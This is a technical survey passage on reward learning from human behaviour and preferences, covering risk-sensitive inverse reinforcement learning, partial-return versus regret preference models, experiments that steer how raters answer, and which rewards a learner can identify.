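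Lazzati and Metelli point out a more basic difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning. A learner that doesn't know the rewards can't compute their running total, so it would have to store the entire history. Methods that infer attitudes to risk therefore tend to assume that the rewards are known or use a simpler model of the task.

### Inferring caution from driving

In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) model attitudes to risk with a set of possible odds instead of a curved utility. They assume that the expert judges each action by the worst odds in the set. In the safe-or-risky task, suppose the expert thinks the chance of winning could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.5. At 0.4 the gamble is worth -1.6, so she plays safe. If her set contains only 0.5, she is risk-neutral and gambles. If it contains every chance from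 0 to 1, she considers only the worst outcome.

The learner starts with a set that contains all possible odds and uses each demonstration to remove part of it. For example, if an expert gambles, her set can't include any chance of winning below $10/21$, because she would then have declined the gamble based on the worst case. Each removal requires solving one linear program. The rewards can be known or a weighted sum of known features. The method can't restore what it has removed, so it works poorly when an expert's attitude to risk changes halfway through.

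For multi-step tasks, Majumdar and colleagues assume that random events occur only at regular intervals. The expert prepares for the next event, reacts once it has happened, and doesn't plan beyond it.

They tested the method on a driving game with ten people. Each participant had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds the car picked one of five manoeuvres at random, including a sharp slowdown with a probability of 2.5%. One participant dropped well back just before each pick and then caught up again, while another stayed close throughout. The learner trained on one minute of driving per person and predicted another minute.

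The risk-sensitive model predicted the following distance better than the risk-neutral model for eight of the ten participants. For the most cautious driver, the average error fell from 9.1 to 6.7. But for one participant it rose from 5.6 to 11.6, because the learner had ruled out hardly any odds. Across all ten, the average error was 5.9 for the risk-sensitive model and 6.0 for the risk-neutral one. Without the participant whose error rose to 11.6, the averages were 5.2 and 6.0.

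The participants also didn't know the true probabilities, which the risk-neutral model used. Someone who overestimated the chance of a slowdown would have looked cautious, and the method can't distinguish that error from actual caution.

Lazzati and Metelli say that a later extension, *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, allows for nested stages of planning. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) instead fits a value function from prospect theory, a psychological model of how people weigh gains and losses. Its action probabilities depend only on the current state, so the model can't represent someone who takes more risks after a good start.

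### Learning the utility curve

Lazzati and Metelli assume that the expert maximises $\mathbb{E}[u(G)]$, and try to find $u$. The learner knows the rewards and that $u$ is continuous and strictly increasing. The values of $u$ at the lowest and highest return are fixed, since adding a constant to a utility or multiplying it by a positive constant doesn't affect any choice. In a deterministic task, the trajectory with the highest return is optimal under every such $u$, so demonstrations provide no information about $u$.

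Even when outcomes are random, demonstrations in a single task reveal little about the expert's utility. Suppose $u(-10) = 0$ and $u(11) = 1$ in the safe-or-risky task. An expert who plays safe shows only that $u(0)$ is at least 0.5. Values of 0.55 and 0.95 both fit, but if the chance of winning rises to 0.8, an expert with $u(0) = 0.55$ would gamble and one with $u(0) = 0.95$ would not. Lazzati and Metelli prove that when the transition probabilities or the rewards change, two utilities that fit the demonstrations equally well may not share a single optimal policy. Even in the original task, a policy that is almost optimal for one of them can be much worse for the other.

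Demonstrations from several tasks narrow the range. If we gradually raise the chance of winning, the expert starts to gamble when that chance reaches $u(0)$, which is 0.69 for the square-root utility. Repeating this with other safe payments would give the rest of the curve. Lazzati and Metelli prove that optimal behaviour in all possible tasks with a given set of states and actions determines $u$ uniquely if there are at least three states, two actions and two steps.

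One of their two algorithms checks whether a proposed utility fits the demonstrations. The other searches for one that does:

1. It computes the best policy for its current guess at $u$, using the running total.
2. It compares how often that policy and the expert obtain each return.
3. It lowers $u$ at returns that the policy obtains more often than the expert and raises it at returns that the expert obtains more often.
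4. It adjusts the result so that $u$ never decreases or becomes too steep, and repeats.

They also asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step task with money as the reward, for different states, times and running totals. Ten gave answers that depended on the running total. This is evidence against a linear utility, though the sample is small, the choices were hypothetical, and asking about the running total may have encouraged people to consider it. The answers also don't show that the participants maximised the expectation of any $u$. The search converged fastest on these answers with very large steps, which Lazzati and Metelli attribute to the many utilities that fit behaviour in a single task.

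### Matching the whole distribution of returns

An imitator may not need to know $u$, because if its returns have the same distribution as the expert's, it does equally well under every $u$. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, therefore minimise the distance between the two distributions, measured as the area between their cumulative curves. They still assume that the rewards are known. They prove that a policy based on the state, the time and the reward accumulated so far can always match the expert's return distribution exactly. If the policy ignores the accumulated reward, the distance can be at least 0.5, even in a three-step task.

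Their simpler algorithm counts how often the expert took each action for each combination of state, time and rounded running total of reward, and copies those frequencies. On 50 small random tasks with history-dependent experts, its average error fell from 0.081 with 20 demonstrations to 0.005 with 10,000. Ordinary behavioural cloning, which does the same without the running total, had its error fall only from 0.099 to 0.068, and it almost stopped improving after 300 demonstrations. When the expert ignored past reward, ordinary cloning was slightly better because it had less to estimate.

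Counting works poorly when there are many states. With 300 states, the error was 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations. The other algorithm estimates the expert's distribution of returns directly and then computes a policy to match it. It needs the transition probabilities, but the number of demonstrations it requires doesn't depend on the number of states. In the 300-state tasks, the estimated distribution was off by 0.008 after 10,000 demonstrations. If the rewards are unknown, a manageable number of demonstrations is still enough in principle, but no practical algorithm exists yet.

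Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer unknown rewards that can vary by chance for the same action. Their method searches for reward distributions under which the expert's returns are at least as high as the imitator's at every percentile. This condition, called first-order stochastic dominance, is equivalent to the expert having at least as high an expected utility as the imitator under every increasing utility function $u$.

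The attitude to risk is assumed here. In the main experiments, the imitator maximises the average of its worst 5% of returns. Assuming a risk attitude lets the learner distinguish a risky reward from a low one. In a small grid with two goals, a cautious agent chose the reliable goal in nine of ten runs. The learner correctly inferred that the other goal also had a high average reward but was unpredictable. From these runs alone, a risk-neutral learner could equally have concluded that the other goal was worth less.

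Wu and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots that risked a large random penalty for running too fast or leaning too far. With ten demonstrations, it scored close to the expert on a running robot (3,469 against 3,540) and a hopping one (886 against 892), while behavioural cloning scored 2,828 and 346. The experts had learned to be cautious through a worst-case criterion similar to the one the method assumes, which helps the method. Wu and colleagues report that other risk measures also work if they aren't too far from the expert's, and leave learning the measure from demonstrations to future work.

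### Should a rational agent's utility be linear?

One could object that a rational agent has no reason to be cautious about reward at all. The argument needs three premises:

1. The agent's choices obey the axioms of expected utility. Each policy is then a lottery with returns as prizes, and the agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[u(G)]$ for some continuous, increasing $u$.
2. Reward that the agent has already collected doesn't affect how it ranks its remaining options.
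3. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't affect the ranking either, because the unit of reward is arbitrary.

Only linear and exponential utilities satisfy the first two premises. An exponential utility such as $u(G) = -e^{-0.001G}$ is cautious, but past reward multiplies the expected utility of every option by the same factor, so it doesn't change which option the agent prefers. The premise about units rules out exponential utilities and leaves only linear ones. For example, an agent with the utility above accepts an even chance of +11 or -10 but refuses an even chance of +1,100 or -1,000, which is the same gamble in units 100 times smaller.

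The premise about past reward is doubtful if reward is something like money, since a rich person can reasonably worry less about losing 10 than a poor person. It is more plausible if each reward already measures how much that step matters to the person. But this assumes that the contributions of different steps add up, which someone with a square-root utility would deny. With Kim and colleagues' construction, a designer can always get an additive utility by including the running total in the state. So the disagreement is about whether rewards that depend only on the original state and action are enough.

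People's observed choices also conflict with the premises. The lab members whose answers depended on the running total violated the premise about past reward, but a curved $u$ can account for their answers. Majumdar and colleagues cite a more fundamental violation, the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People who can win $10 by drawing red prefer the known urn, and they still prefer it when black wins instead. No $u$ can explain this, because both urns offer the same two prizes, so the choices would require red and black each to have a probability below one half in the unknown urn. An agent that judges each bet by its worst possible odds would make these choices. The risk measures that Majumdar and colleagues use satisfy the premises about past reward and units but depart from expected utility.

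A learner has to model the choices people actually make, even if, as a defender of linear utility can argue, those choices are mistakes. Suppose a cautious person turns down the gamble, and the learner is given that losing is worth -10 to her and playing safe 0. If it assumes that she is risk-neutral, it will infer that winning is worth less than 10 to her. If it then had to choose for her between that prize and a certain reward of 10, it would take the 10, although the prize is worth 11 to her.

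## Comparing short segments: partial return and regret

In a task without chance, a cautious person and a risk-neutral one make the same choices. Scoring outcomes also gives the same answers as scoring decisions, as long as people compare whole trajectories from the same start. The answers differ again when researchers cut the trajectories into segments, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017 and many others have since.

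A return includes the later consequences of every action because it covers the rest of the episode, while a partial return counts only the rewards within the segment. In a chess game whose only reward comes at the end, every segment from the middle of the game has a partial return of zero, including one in which a player gives away her queen. A value-based score reflects the loss of the queen, because the position has a lower value at the end of the segment than at the start.

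### Two scores for a segment

Knox and colleagues compare two preference models that differ only in this respect. Both apply the logistic rule to the difference $x$ between the two scores, which gives the probability $\text{logistic}(x)$. Let $\sigma$ be a segment of $n$ steps that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_n$. With $\gamma = 1$, its partial return is

$$\Sigma_\sigma r = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

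and the partial-return model is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\Sigma_{\sigma_1} r - \Sigma_{\sigma_2} r\right).$$

The regret of a segment adds up how much expected return each action gives away compared with a best action:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right] = -\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

It is zero if every action in the segment is optimal and positive otherwise. Less regret is better, so the order of the segments is reversed in the regret model:

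$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\right).$$

The formula for regret doesn't mention the partial return, but the partial return is in it. If each action has only one possible result, then $Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. For a segment of two steps, the regret is therefore

$$\left[V^*(s_0) - r_0 - V^*(s_1)\right] + \left[V^*(s_1) - r_1 - V^*(s_2)\right] = V^*(s_0) - \left(r_0 + r_1 + V^*(s_2)\right).$$

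The value of the middle state cancels. In a longer segment all the intermediate values cancel in the same way, which leaves

$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left(\Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_n)\right).$$

The subscript stands for "deterministic". The first term is the best return the agent could have obtained from the start of the segment, and the bracket is the best total it can still reach after making the segment's moves. The partial-return model keeps the middle term and drops the two state values.

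The partial return and regret models give identical probabilities if the task is deterministic and both segments begin in the same state and run to the end of the episode, because the start values cancel and the end values are zero. If the segments share a start state but stop midway, only the start values cancel.

### Where the models disagree

Knox and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a grid on which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Suppose the goal is six steps away. In one segment the agent takes two steps away from the goal, and in the other it takes two steps towards it.

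| | Two steps away | Two steps closer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial return | -2 | -2 |
| Value of the start state | -6 | -6 |
| Value of the end state | -8 | -4 |
| Regret | $-6 - (-2 - 8) = 4$ | $-6 - (-2 - 4) = 0$ |

Under the partial-return model, a person is equally likely to choose either segment. Under the regret model, she chooses the second with 98% probability. The same problem affects any task in which the reward is constant until the end, such as a football match or a race to finish quickly.

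The models can also predict opposite preferences. In another of their examples, one segment shows a car heading for a brick wall at high speed and ends just before the crash. In the other, a crash is about to happen, but the car escapes with a scrape. If a crash has a reward of -100 and a scrape -5, the first segment has a partial return of 0, because the crash has not happened yet, and the second has a partial return of -5. But the first driver began in safety and can no longer avoid the crash, so the first segment's regret is $0 - (0 - 100) = 100$. The second driver could not have done better than a scrape, so the second segment's regret is $-5 - (-5 + 0) = 0$. A learner that assumes partial return would take a person's preference for the second segment as evidence that scraping a wall is better than driving towards it.

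In tasks with chance, the short formula and the full one no longer agree. The start state of the safe-or-risky task has an optimal value of 0.5, and every segment there ends the episode:

| Segment | Partial return | Regret | Deterministic regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky, lucky | 11 | 0 | $0.5 - 11 = -10.5$ |
| Safe | 0 | 0.5 | $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$ |
| Risky, unlucky | -10 | 0 | $0.5 + 10 = 10.5$ |

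Unlike regret, deterministic regret is affected by luck, so it ranks the three segments in the same order as partial return does. It is negative for the lucky gamble because that gamble turned out better than the best policy does on average.

That doesn't make the short formula useless in such tasks. Knox and colleagues suggest that it may suit people who judge by what happened but still look beyond the end of the segment. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (short for reinforcement learning from human feedback), treat it as a third preference model. They reverse the sign and call the score the change in expected return:

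$$\left(\Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_n)\right) - V^*(s_0).$$

Someone who scores segments this way rates a gamble highly if it leaves the agent in a good position, even if the gamble was unwise.

### The delivery study

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. The player moves a van one cell at a time. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either ends the game. A move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, and a roadblock adds another $1. A coin earns $1 but stays where it is, so at best it cancels the cost of the move. They deliberately made bad play easy to spot but the best route hard to work out from most cells, to test the regret model in conditions where people can't always recognise optimal behaviour.

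Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk learned the payoffs from instructions and practice games, then played two rounds on the study's map. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". Of the 143 participants, 58 did poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. Knox and colleagues excluded both groups, which left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

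They then gave each model the true rewards, fitted only a scale factor, and tested its predictions on held-out answers. They also tried a more flexible model, in which they fitted separate weights for the start value, the partial return and the end value. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer, so lower is better. The last column converts each loss back into a typical probability (a geometric mean).

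| Model | Weights on start value, partial return, end value | Test loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin flip | none | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0, 1, 0 | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | -1, 1, 1 | 0.57 | 56% |
| Fitted weights | -0.53, 1, 0.94 | 0.55 | 58% |

The regret model predicts people better, but neither model predicts them well. Some of the error is unavoidable, because no model can have a loss below 0.69 on a "same" answer. The fitted weights show that participants gave the end state almost as much weight as the money earned along the way, close to the equal weighting that the regret model assumes. They gave the start state only about half the weight it has in that model, so a segment got some credit just because the van began in a good position.

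A separate check supports the role of the state values. Among pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment where the van's position improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

In the next test, Knox and colleagues used each model to infer rewards from the preferences, computed an optimal policy for those rewards and scored it under the true rewards. Random moves score 0 on their scale and optimal play scores 1, and they called anything above 0.9 near-optimal. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, though the regret model's were almost always slightly better. With between 18 and 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often.

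The partial-return model did this well only because Knox and colleagues had collected extra data for it. In the first 1,437 preferences, both segments in a pair always had the same number of moves. Adding a fixed amount to the reward for every move changes both partial returns by the same amount, so these preferences can't show whether driving costs money or earns it. With these data, the policy learned using the partial-return model scored -12.7, far worse than random moves, while the one learned using the regret model scored 0.999. The second batch of data included pairs in which one segment ended early, and removing only these pairs brought the partial-return model's score back down to -12.7.

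The regret model also did better with simulated preferences. On 100 random maps, each model learned from preferences it had generated itself, so its assumption about the judge was correct. With 30 preferences per map, the regret model led to near-optimal policies on 83 maps and the partial-return model on 73. With 3,000, the numbers were 96 and 91. The regret model's advantage therefore doesn't come only from describing people better.

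In a smaller experiment with noise-free simulated answers, Knox and colleagues varied segment length. The partial-return model did better as segments became longer and matched the regret model at 20 steps. This fits the explanation that the problem comes from cutting segments short, since a longer segment contains more of the consequences of its early actions.

The human results may not carry over to other tasks. They come from one small deterministic map, on which regret and the change in expected return are the same, so the study can't show whether people discount luck. The participants had learned the payoffs and played on the map themselves, which may have encouraged them to think about where the van could go next. People who watch an unfamiliar robot lack this practice. Knox and colleagues also chose many of the pairs because the two models make different predictions about them. This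 sharpens the comparison, but the gap in loss would probably be smaller on randomly chosen pairs.

### The case for partial return

Despite these results, the partial-return model has remained popular because it is easier to compute. The learner scores a segment by adding up its estimated rewards. The regret model requires the optimal state and action values, which change whenever the learner updates its reward estimates.

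In the delivery study, Knox and colleagues prepared 70 policies in advance so that they didn't have to solve the game again for each set of candidate rewards. The learner could quickly compute each policy's value under those rewards and use roughly the best one in place of the optimal policy. The regret model still took longer to train. Its loss also rose and fell in cycles during training, so the researchers kept the best fit instead of the last one. The rewards had only six adjustable weights, and Knox and colleagues left larger problems to later work.

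The partial-return model also assumes less about what the judge knows. A person can see that a robot spilled something without knowing how a perfect controller would have moved, whereas the regret model assumes she can recognise optimal behaviour.

Partial return would be the safer choice for a designer who has no idea how people judge. When Knox and colleagues generated answers with one model and fitted the other, the partial-return model learned better from regret-based answers than the regret model did from partial-return answers. But they argue that people don't appear to judge by partial return, so the worse mismatch is unlikely to arise.

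The mismatch is milder when a learner assumes partial return but receives regret-based answers. Lin and Brown (2026) point out in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* that such a learner learns approximate optimal advantages in place of rewards, and that these still lead to an optimal policy. They study how to learn shared safety rules from many users, describe both models as mainstream, and design their method to work with either.

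### Influencing how people answer

A designer who prefers one of the models for practical reasons can also try to get people to answer in line with it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in five experiments, trying to change how people turn their goals into answers without changing the goals themselves.

The first experiment used the delivery game and 124 participants in three groups. One group saw the partial return of each segment, one saw its regret, labeled "opportunity cost", and a control group saw neither. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers. The experiment is a proof of concept, since a real system can't display scores based on rewards it hasn't learned yet.

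The second experiment instead trained ten participants to calculate the partial return, or "score so far", and another ten to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus the value of the end state. This score is enough to rank segments by regret because both segments in each pair had the same start. After practising on pairs with feedback, the participants compared 50 new pairs without help, and the question named the quantity they had learned. In the third experiment, people went through the same training and then judged segments from a different game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth, with different payoffs.

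The fourth experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", as in the two training experiments. The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The fifth experiment also varied the question and added tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random, which makes the change in expected return differ from regret. The question meant to encourage preferences based on the change in expected return was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

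The table gives the share of answers that match the target model's prediction when we treat the model as free of noise.

| Experiment | Target model | Control group | Influenced group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
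| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question only | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Question only, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

In all four deterministic experiments, regret matched the control groups' answers better than partial return did, usually by 13 to 15 percentage points. This supports the 2022 finding with new participants and, in the spaceship game, different payoffs.

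People are easier to move towards partial return because they already lean towards regret. Displaying the scores had a large effect for both models, and so did training for partial return. Training for regret had a smaller effect in the delivery game and none in the spaceship game. The question about immediate outcomes produced a modest but statistically significant shift, while the question about decision-making produced no clear shift in either version of the game. In the game with tunnels, asking which path people would "start with" had no significant effect on agreement with the intended model. Instead, it unintentionally produced a significant improvement in the regret model's fit, as measured by loss.

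Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret group was too tired by the time it reached the spaceship game. Its members rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.2 in the partial-return group, and they were less confident in their calculations. But 2.4 is still close to "very easy". The researchers also suggest that there was less room for improvement because 73% of the control group's answers already agreed with regret. This explanation seems at least as important. None of the interventions raised agreement with regret above 76%.

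When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher taught score was better, participants trained in the delivery game gave an average of 6.3 out of 7 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. Training for partial return can therefore make people give answers they don't fully endorse. The learner can still recover the right goals from these answers if it interprets them as comparisons of partial return.

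In most of the experiments, the influenced answers also led to better policies when the learner assumed the matching model. The main exception was the group trained for partial return in the delivery game, whose answers followed the model closely but led to poor policies. The pairs came from random moves and lacked comparisons in which one van reached the destination early, so the answers didn't determine the cost of a move, as in the first batch of the 2022 data. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with an early arrival led to near-optimal policies more often.

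All but the first experiment were small, with nine or ten people per group. The statistical tests treat every answer as a separate observation, although each person gave about 50, so the differences are less certain than the significance levels suggest. In the second experiment, the comprehension test removed nine participants each from the control and partial-return groups but only one from the regret group, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

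Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting both kinds of answer on purpose. In the safe-or-risky task, answers about outcomes would show the order of the three payoffs, and answers about decisions would show whether the gamble is worth taking.

### A model between the two

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, keep the idea that people look beyond the end of a segment but drop the assumption that they imagine optimal play from there. In their model, the judge expects the agent to carry on as it has been doing. For a segment with $L$ state-action pairs, the score is

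$$u(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\left[Q^{\pi}(s_L,a_L) + \xi\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the behaviour policy and $\xi$ is the judge's error in estimating the last action's value. The error can be of any kind as long as its size never exceeds some limit $\nu$. A person who watches a robot walk can form an impression of how it usually walks, even if she has no idea how the best possible controller would do it.

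Unlike regret, this score doesn't subtract the value of the start state, so a segment that begins near the goal scores well almost regardless of what the agent does in it. In the delivery study, the start state had about half the weight that the regret model gives it, which is some reason to doubt that people judge by this score. Knox and colleagues also tested a similar score, the partial return plus the optimal value of the end state. When they learned rewards from the human answers, the regret model did at least as well as this score for every amount of data.

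SP3O, the algorithm built on the new model, updates the policy without learning a reward function. It collects many answers about the same pair of segments and uses the logistic rule in reverse to estimate the difference between their scores. If 73% of the answers favour one segment, the estimated difference is about 1. The algorithm then makes the actions in the better segment more likely and those in the worse segment less likely, in proportion to this difference. Assmus and colleagues prove that, if the current policy produced the segments, these updates point in the same direction on average as updates from whole trajectories.

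Their analysis also addresses how long the segments should be. If the judge can watch $N$ steps in total, the error in the estimated value of the policy is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{L\,\ln(2/\delta)\,/\,N}}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}.$$

The first term grows with $L$ because longer segments mean fewer comparisons. The second term shrinks because the judge's guess about the future applies to a later, more heavily discounted part of the run. With $\gamma = 0.99$, lengthening segments from 5 steps to 50 makes the first term about 3.2 times as large and reduces the second by about 36%. The best length therefore depends on how many steps the judge can watch, and in simulations with a running robot, it increased with that number.

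Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O on three simulated robots with three algorithms that also work without a reward function but need comparisons of whole trajectories. Each algorithm's judge watched roughly the same number of steps. The advantage of segments grew with the length of the task. In the longest tasks, on every robot, SP3O beat all three other algorithms with at least one of the three segment lengths tried.

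In these experiments, a program rather than people provided the preferences. It computed them from the true rewards, generated 50 answers for each pair, and used the rewards the robot later collected as its estimate of future reward. A person who sees only a short clip has to guess what comes next, and few projects could collect 50 human answers for every pair.

A second test trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model from 2021, to write less toxic text. SP3O compared single sentences, while the two other algorithms compared whole passages. On short passages, SP3O did better than one of them and about as well as the other. As the passages became longer, SP3O reached low toxicity sooner, while the other two took longer. But the program that supplied the preferences rated each sentence only on its own wording, not on what might follow, so the result is evidence for comparing short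 pieces of text but doesn't test the assumption that people look beyond the end of a segment.

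## What each definition allows a learner to recover

More data can't always make up for a poor choice of preference model. Even if a person follows the model exactly and answers unlimited questions, her answers may fit several reward functions that make different behaviour optimal. Knox and colleagues compare partial return and regret by what a learner could recover in this ideal case, leaving aside which model people actually follow.

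### Identifying the optimal policies

Suppose a judge follows a preference model and compares every possible pair of segments of some fixed length, each pair infinitely often. The learner then looks for the rewards and discount factor that make the judge's answers most probable. Knox and colleagues call the model identifiable if, for every task and segment length, every best fit has the same set of optimal policies as the judge's own rewards and discount factor. The learner doesn't need to recover the exact rewards, because doubling all of them, for example, changes no optimal policy.

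The regret model is identifiable, and the proof is short:

1. With unlimited answers, the best-fitting rewards reproduce all the judge's preference probabilities, so they rank the segments in the same order as her own rewards do.
2. Only segments made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret, so these are the ones at the top of the ranking.
3. Every optimal action occurs in at least one of these segments, because the agent can take it and then continue optimally.
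4. The top segments therefore show which actions are optimal in each state, and this determines the set of optimal policies.

In the safe-or-risky task with a prize of 11, both outcomes of the risky action have zero regret and tie for first in the ranking, so the learner can tell that the risky action is optimal. With a prize of 9, only the safe choice has zero regret. The proof uses only the ranking of the segments, so it holds whether or not the answers are noisy.

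### Where partial return falls short

Knox and colleagues prove that the partial-return model isn't identifiable in three situations. The simplest involves a judge without noise, who always picks the segment with the higher partial return. In the safe-or-risky task, her ranking is the same for both prizes:

| | Prize 11 | Prize 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking by partial return | win, safe, loss | win, safe, loss |
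| Ranking by regret | win and loss tied, then safe | safe, then win and loss tied |
| Expected return of the gamble | 0.5 | -0.5 |
| Best action | risky | safe |

A learner cannot work out whether to gamble from answers based on partial return, however many it receives, because partial return ranks a lucky gamble above an unlucky one. Deterministic regret ranks them the same way, so it has the same weakness.

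The problem can also arise in deterministic tasks. Suppose an agent can leave a building through a door, for a reward of −3, or along a corridor in two steps with equal rewards. If each corridor step gives −1, the corridor is better, with a return of −2 against −3. If each gives −2, the door is better, with a return of −3 against −4. A judge who sees one step at a time prefers a corridor step to the door in both cases. Knox and colleagues show how to build a task like this for any segment length, by making the longer route one step longer than the segments.

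Even with noise, comparisons of equally long segments, like those in the delivery study, can't reveal a constant added to all rewards, because it raises both partial returns by the same amount. This is harmless if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, but not if the agent can affect when the episode ends. On a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, adding 2 makes the reward +1, and the best policy is never to reach the goal. Regret preferences do change when a constant alters the best actions, because different segments then have zero regret. Knox and colleagues suggest that the common practice of giving every episode the same length may be partly a response to this weakness of partial return.

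With one-step segments, the learner can't recover the discount factor from partial returns either, because each partial return is just the immediate reward, which isn't discounted. In the engine-replacement problem with $\gamma = 0.9$, the owner should replace a worn engine. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the owner should keep it, since keeping it is worth 0.40 and replacing it 0.23. A judge who scores single steps by their reward gives the same answers in both cases, but a judge who scores them by regret prefers replacing the worn engine in the first case and keeping it in the second.

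### Information in the errors

With logistic noise, the judge's answers depend, in principle, on whether the prize is 11 or 9. She picks the safe choice over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11 and once in 8,100 if it is 9. After 1,000 comparisons, the chance that she has always picked the win is 98% with the larger prize and 88% with the smaller one, so the learner will probably have learned no more by then than it would from a judge without noise.

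What a learner recovers also depends on why people make errors. Suppose the judge clicks the wrong button in 1% of comparisons. These slips greatly outnumber the logistic errors, so the judge picks the better outcome about 99% of the time in every pair. If each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting rewards put the win as far above the safe choice as the loss is below it. The learner therefore values the gamble at almost exactly zero, whichever prize it offers.

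No reward function fits these answers exactly. Under the logistic rule, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of the choice, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two choice probabilities. The win's lead over the loss should therefore equal its lead over the safe choice plus the safe choice's lead over the loss, but all three leads are about 4.6. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a reward function can represent people's choice probabilities only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of options. The paper studies judges with limited attention, which only rescales the rewards if it is the same for every comparison. If attention varies, the condition generally fails, and a reward function that explains all the choices may not exist.

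Comparisons of distributions over trajectories are a safer way to learn how large the gaps are. A person can be asked to choose between playing safe, which is worth 0, and an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. Even if her answers contain no noise, she accepts the gamble when the prize is 11 and refuses it when the prize is 9. If the learner varies the odds, she switches at a 47.6% chance of winning with the larger prize and at 52.6% with the smaller one, so the learner can infer the size of the prize relative to the loss. Economists call this cardinal information, in contrast to the ordinal information in a ranking. Regret judgements also contain some cardinal information, because the regret of an action depends on all its possible outcomes.

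*Sign-SZPO* (2025) proposes that, in practice, a person can judge a distribution from a batch of sample runs. In one of its examples, one action always earns 1, and another earns 5 with 20% probability and otherwise nothing. Both average 1, but the certain action wins 80% of comparisons between single runs. If the judge compares the totals of 100 runs, the certain action wins 46% of comparisons, the risky one wins 44%, and the rest are ties.

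### Which rewards a learner can't tell apart

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues ask more generally which changes to a reward function leave a given kind of data unchanged. Even unlimited data of that kind can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by such a change. Whether this matters depends on how the learned reward will be used. For example, if all the rewards that fit the data have the same optimal policies, a designer who only wants an optimal policy can pick any of them.

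Two kinds of change are especially important. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Changing the payoffs of the gamble from 11 and -10 to 0.5 and 0.5 is an example. Potential shaping replaces the reward with

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero once the episode has ended. Along a trajectory, each state's $\Phi$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel. Only the start state's term remains:

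$$G'(\tau) = G(\tau) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If all trajectories start in the same state, shaping lowers every return by the same amount and does not change how the trajectories compare. It can change comparisons between segments, because the return of a segment that stops midway also depends on the $\Phi$ of its last state.

The table leaves aside rewards for steps that the agent can never take.

| What the learner observes | Changes to the reward that it can't detect |
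| --- | --- |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with $\Phi = 0$ in all start states |
| Whole-trajectory comparisons with logistic noise | Shaping with the same $\Phi$ in all start states |
| Segment comparisons with logistic noise | None |
| Segment comparisons without noise | Multiplication by a positive number and, in some tasks, other changes that keep the order of the rewards |
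| Comparisons of distributions over whole trajectories | Shaping with the same $\Phi$ in all start states, and multiplication by a positive number |
| Action values under a known policy, or optimal action values | Redistribution |
| Action probabilities in Bayesian or maximum causal entropy IRL | Redistribution and shaping |
| The set of optimal policies | Any change that leaves the best actions in every state the same |

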